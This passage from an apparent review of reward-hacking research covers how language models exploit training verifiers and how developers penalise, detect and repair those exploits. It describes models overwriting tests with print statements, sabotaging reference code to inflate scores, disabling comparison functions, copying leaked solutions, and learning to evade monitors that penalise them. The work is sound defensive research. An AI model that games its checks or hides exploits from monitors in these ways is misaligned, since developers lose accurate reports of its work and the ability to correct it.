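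- A language model judge fell to about 50% accuracy during training, although it still caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. The penalty still gave some protection, while two of the three dropping runs turned to hacking. The judge's many false alarms also noticeably reduced real performance in both cases.

Penalties therefore prevented hacking more reliably. Dropping did less damage to honest learning, and models trained that way solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties at the same monitor accuracy (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). The individual hack rates are quite uncertain because each combination had three runs and the outcomes were mostly all or nothing.

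The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the developer wants it to exploit the tests, then removing that instruction after training. They hoped the model would then not hack unless asked. The method helped in some runs and hardly at all in others, and the prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced performance the most.

The failed penalty run has a simple explanation. With 90% of hacks caught, the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, while a wrong answer earned 0.5. Hacking still paid better than failing. If a pass is worth R points and the monitor catches a share c of hacks, the penalty P has to satisfy

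$$P > \frac{R}{c}$$

for hacking to pay worse than an honest failure. Here that means more than 3.33 points. A score of zero, which is the case P = R, never meets this condition. Even if the monitor catches every hack, hacking only pays the same as an honest failure.

Dropping the flagged samples failed in a different way. In one run, the probe discarded over half of each batch, so the few hacks it missed made up a large part of what remained, and hacks became dominant within a few steps.

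### When hacking comes back

A fall in hacking doesn't prove that a response has worked. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes a similar loophole used with two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. From the start of training, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but failed because their solutions couldn't pass the tests they had written. They went back to honest attempts at around step 10. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements that couldn't fail.

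This result suggests what to watch for after a penalty, though it isn't evidence of a rebound after one, because nobody had intervened. Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, although Llama did. A developer who resumes training after a repair should therefore include enough problems that the model can solve honestly.

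Wu and Tang also compared several responses. Their own method calculates a "shortcut" direction in the model's activations from pairs of sentences, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach. It then reduces the reward of answers that score above their group's average in that direction. For Phi-4-mini, they measured hacking with the loophole open and problems solved with it closed:

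| Training | Hack rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Loophole, shortcut direction suppressed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Loophole, penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Loophole, best shortcut-score penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The last row is the strongest argument for repair, because denying the model access to the tests worked better than any of the penalties. Wu and Tang say that restricting access is generally simpler, but they kept the loophole open to study hacking.

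### How a penalty wears out a signal

Suppose 90% of a model's exploits are plain and 10% are disguised. A judge that catches all the plain ones and none of the disguised ones has a recall of 90%. If a penalty eliminates the plain exploits while the disguised ones keep earning reward, the judge's recall and the number of flags both drop to zero. A developer who looks only at the judge's flags would think the exploits had disappeared.

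The LeetCode experiments hint that models penalized by a monitor may learn to evade it, though too few runs turned to hacking despite a monitor to establish this. In those runs, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one, the answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 found more superfluous and misleading code comments in the hacks that the probe missed. A penalty doesn't always ruin the monitor's signal, since accuracy fell only slightly or even rose in runs that didn't turn to hacking.

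Penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions instead of giving up the exploit. METR similarly argues that, in evaluations, a future model with far less visible bad behaviour might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

An exact check, such as a rule that rejects forbidden axioms, belongs in the verifier, because an answer that uses a forbidden axiom can't pass it. Warning signs such as short answers, sudden success and a judge's suspicion only tend to accompany exploits. If they affect the reward, the model can learn to avoid them and keep the exploit.

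At least some of these detectors should therefore stay out of the reward and serve only to start an investigation. This protection is imperfect because a developer who restarts training until a detector stops flagging exploits is also selecting for models that evade it. But a few restarts select for evasion far less strongly than thousands of rewards do.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial separation between penalising hacks and diagnosing faulty tasks. One judge examines passing code during training, and confirmed hacks get zero reward. Other judges analyse groups of rollouts for suspicious passes and for nearly identical patches that received different grades. Such differences can reveal an unreliable verifier even when no single answer looks wrong.

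### Fuzzing the repaired verifier

A repair that blocks one exploit may leave similar ones working. Fuzzing, or feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs, can find some of these before training resumes. Ray generates wrong answers of known types, such as a program with the right outputs hard-coded or a response that states two contradictory results. He runs each through a loose and a strict version of the verifier and inspects those that only the loose version accepts.

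Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers and 56% of the wrong programs. Adding checks one at a time showed which repairs mattered. For code, ignoring printed text and checking the returned value cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests cut it to zero. For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictions made no difference, but a stricter numerical comparison then cut the rate to zero.

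A verifier can also score well by accepting too little. In Ray's test, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as final. Whether these count as errors depends on how strict the task is about format. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers, but it could parse only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. Another tool, for structured data, rejected all 80 wrong answers only because it couldn't parse any of them.

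Ray planted the bugs and trained no language model, so the percentages don't describe real verifiers. The templates also cover only the kinds of mistakes that someone has thought of. After a confirmed exploit, though, the developer has a real example to vary. In his experiments, Ray altered wrong answers that had already passed and quickly produced a set in which every answer passed the loose verifier.

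### Stronger tests

For ordinary coverage gaps, the developer can generate more tests. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues have a language model write two programs for each problem. One generates inputs, including extreme ones. The other rejects inputs that break the problem's rules, which addresses one of the faults Zhang found in the extra MBPP tests. A reference solution then supplies the expected outputs.

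With the best model, the method produced tests for about 95% of the problems, and the tests caught 93% of a set of wrong programs. Language models wrote those programs to imitate programmers of different skill levels, so the 93% measures how well the tests catch ordinary mistakes. The rate may be much lower for exploits that emerge in training. Models trained with the new tests did 3–5% better on three coding benchmarks.

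### One model attacks, another repairs

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for exploits. A "hacker" model tries to pass without doing the task, and a "fixer" changes the verifier to block whatever worked. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

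The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weaker model find exploits that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. On one KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's time divided by the time of the hacker's program, so the hacker slowed down the reference and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of the 49 attempts made without access to the code used this approach.

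Gemini 3 Flash did the repairs, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the results:

| Benchmark | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks without hints |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% |
| Terminal Bench | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% |

The zeros need some qualification. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution instead of a solver model. The repaired verifier blocked every attack but also rejected every honest solution, because it had disabled a standard way of loading GPU code that the reference didn't use. A further repair restored the acceptance rate to 98%. Terminal Bench did use a solver model, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%.

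Some tasks also cannot be fixed without changing the infrastructure, so a developer would have to either do that or remove them. One such task asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improve on this by first moving the verifier into a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task asks for. They also replay known honest solutions after each repair. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, these were the success rates of Claude Opus 5:

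| Stage | Attack without hints | Attack after reading the verifier | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After separation | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the full loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation prevented many of the blind attacks but did little against an attacker who knew the code. That attacker still succeeded more than half the time after up to 15 rounds of repair. A model in training doesn't normally see the verifier's code, but it gets feedback from thousands of attempts, so the figure for blind attacks may be too optimistic for training.

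One task shows why a single repair is rarely enough. After the fixer added its own tests, the hacker disabled the library function that compared the results. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the hacker overwrote it. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the run early. A verifier repaired once, using attacks collected in advance, still relied on the vulnerable library function. Opus 5 beat that verifier in all three attempts but failed in all three against the version from the full loop.

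### Combining the responses in one training run

Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested their loop inside reinforcement learning, but the Chinese company Xiaomi used a similar process for its own models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the models had learned to pass software-repair tasks by finding the published fix, for example by installing a newer version of the project and copying from it. The developers removed leaked solutions and later project history, and blocked network access to outside copies. A hack agent then searched for anything they had missed. It found many exploits that had not appeared in training, and the developers kept repairing the environments and repeating the search until the agent found no exploit in any of them.

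During training, a grader model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. If it confirmed that an answer relied on a leaked or outside solution, the developers' training process set that answer's reward to zero before calculating the group's advantages. The developers also audited runs offline and used what they found to repair the environments further.

The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean up to 500 hacks per step if the share applies to the whole batch. The grader that confirmed these hacks also helped set the reward, so some of the remaining exploits may be ones it can't recognise. *MiMo-V2.6* compares pass rates and the length of the runs for training with and without the grader, but not hack rates, so it is hard to know how much each measure reduced hacking.
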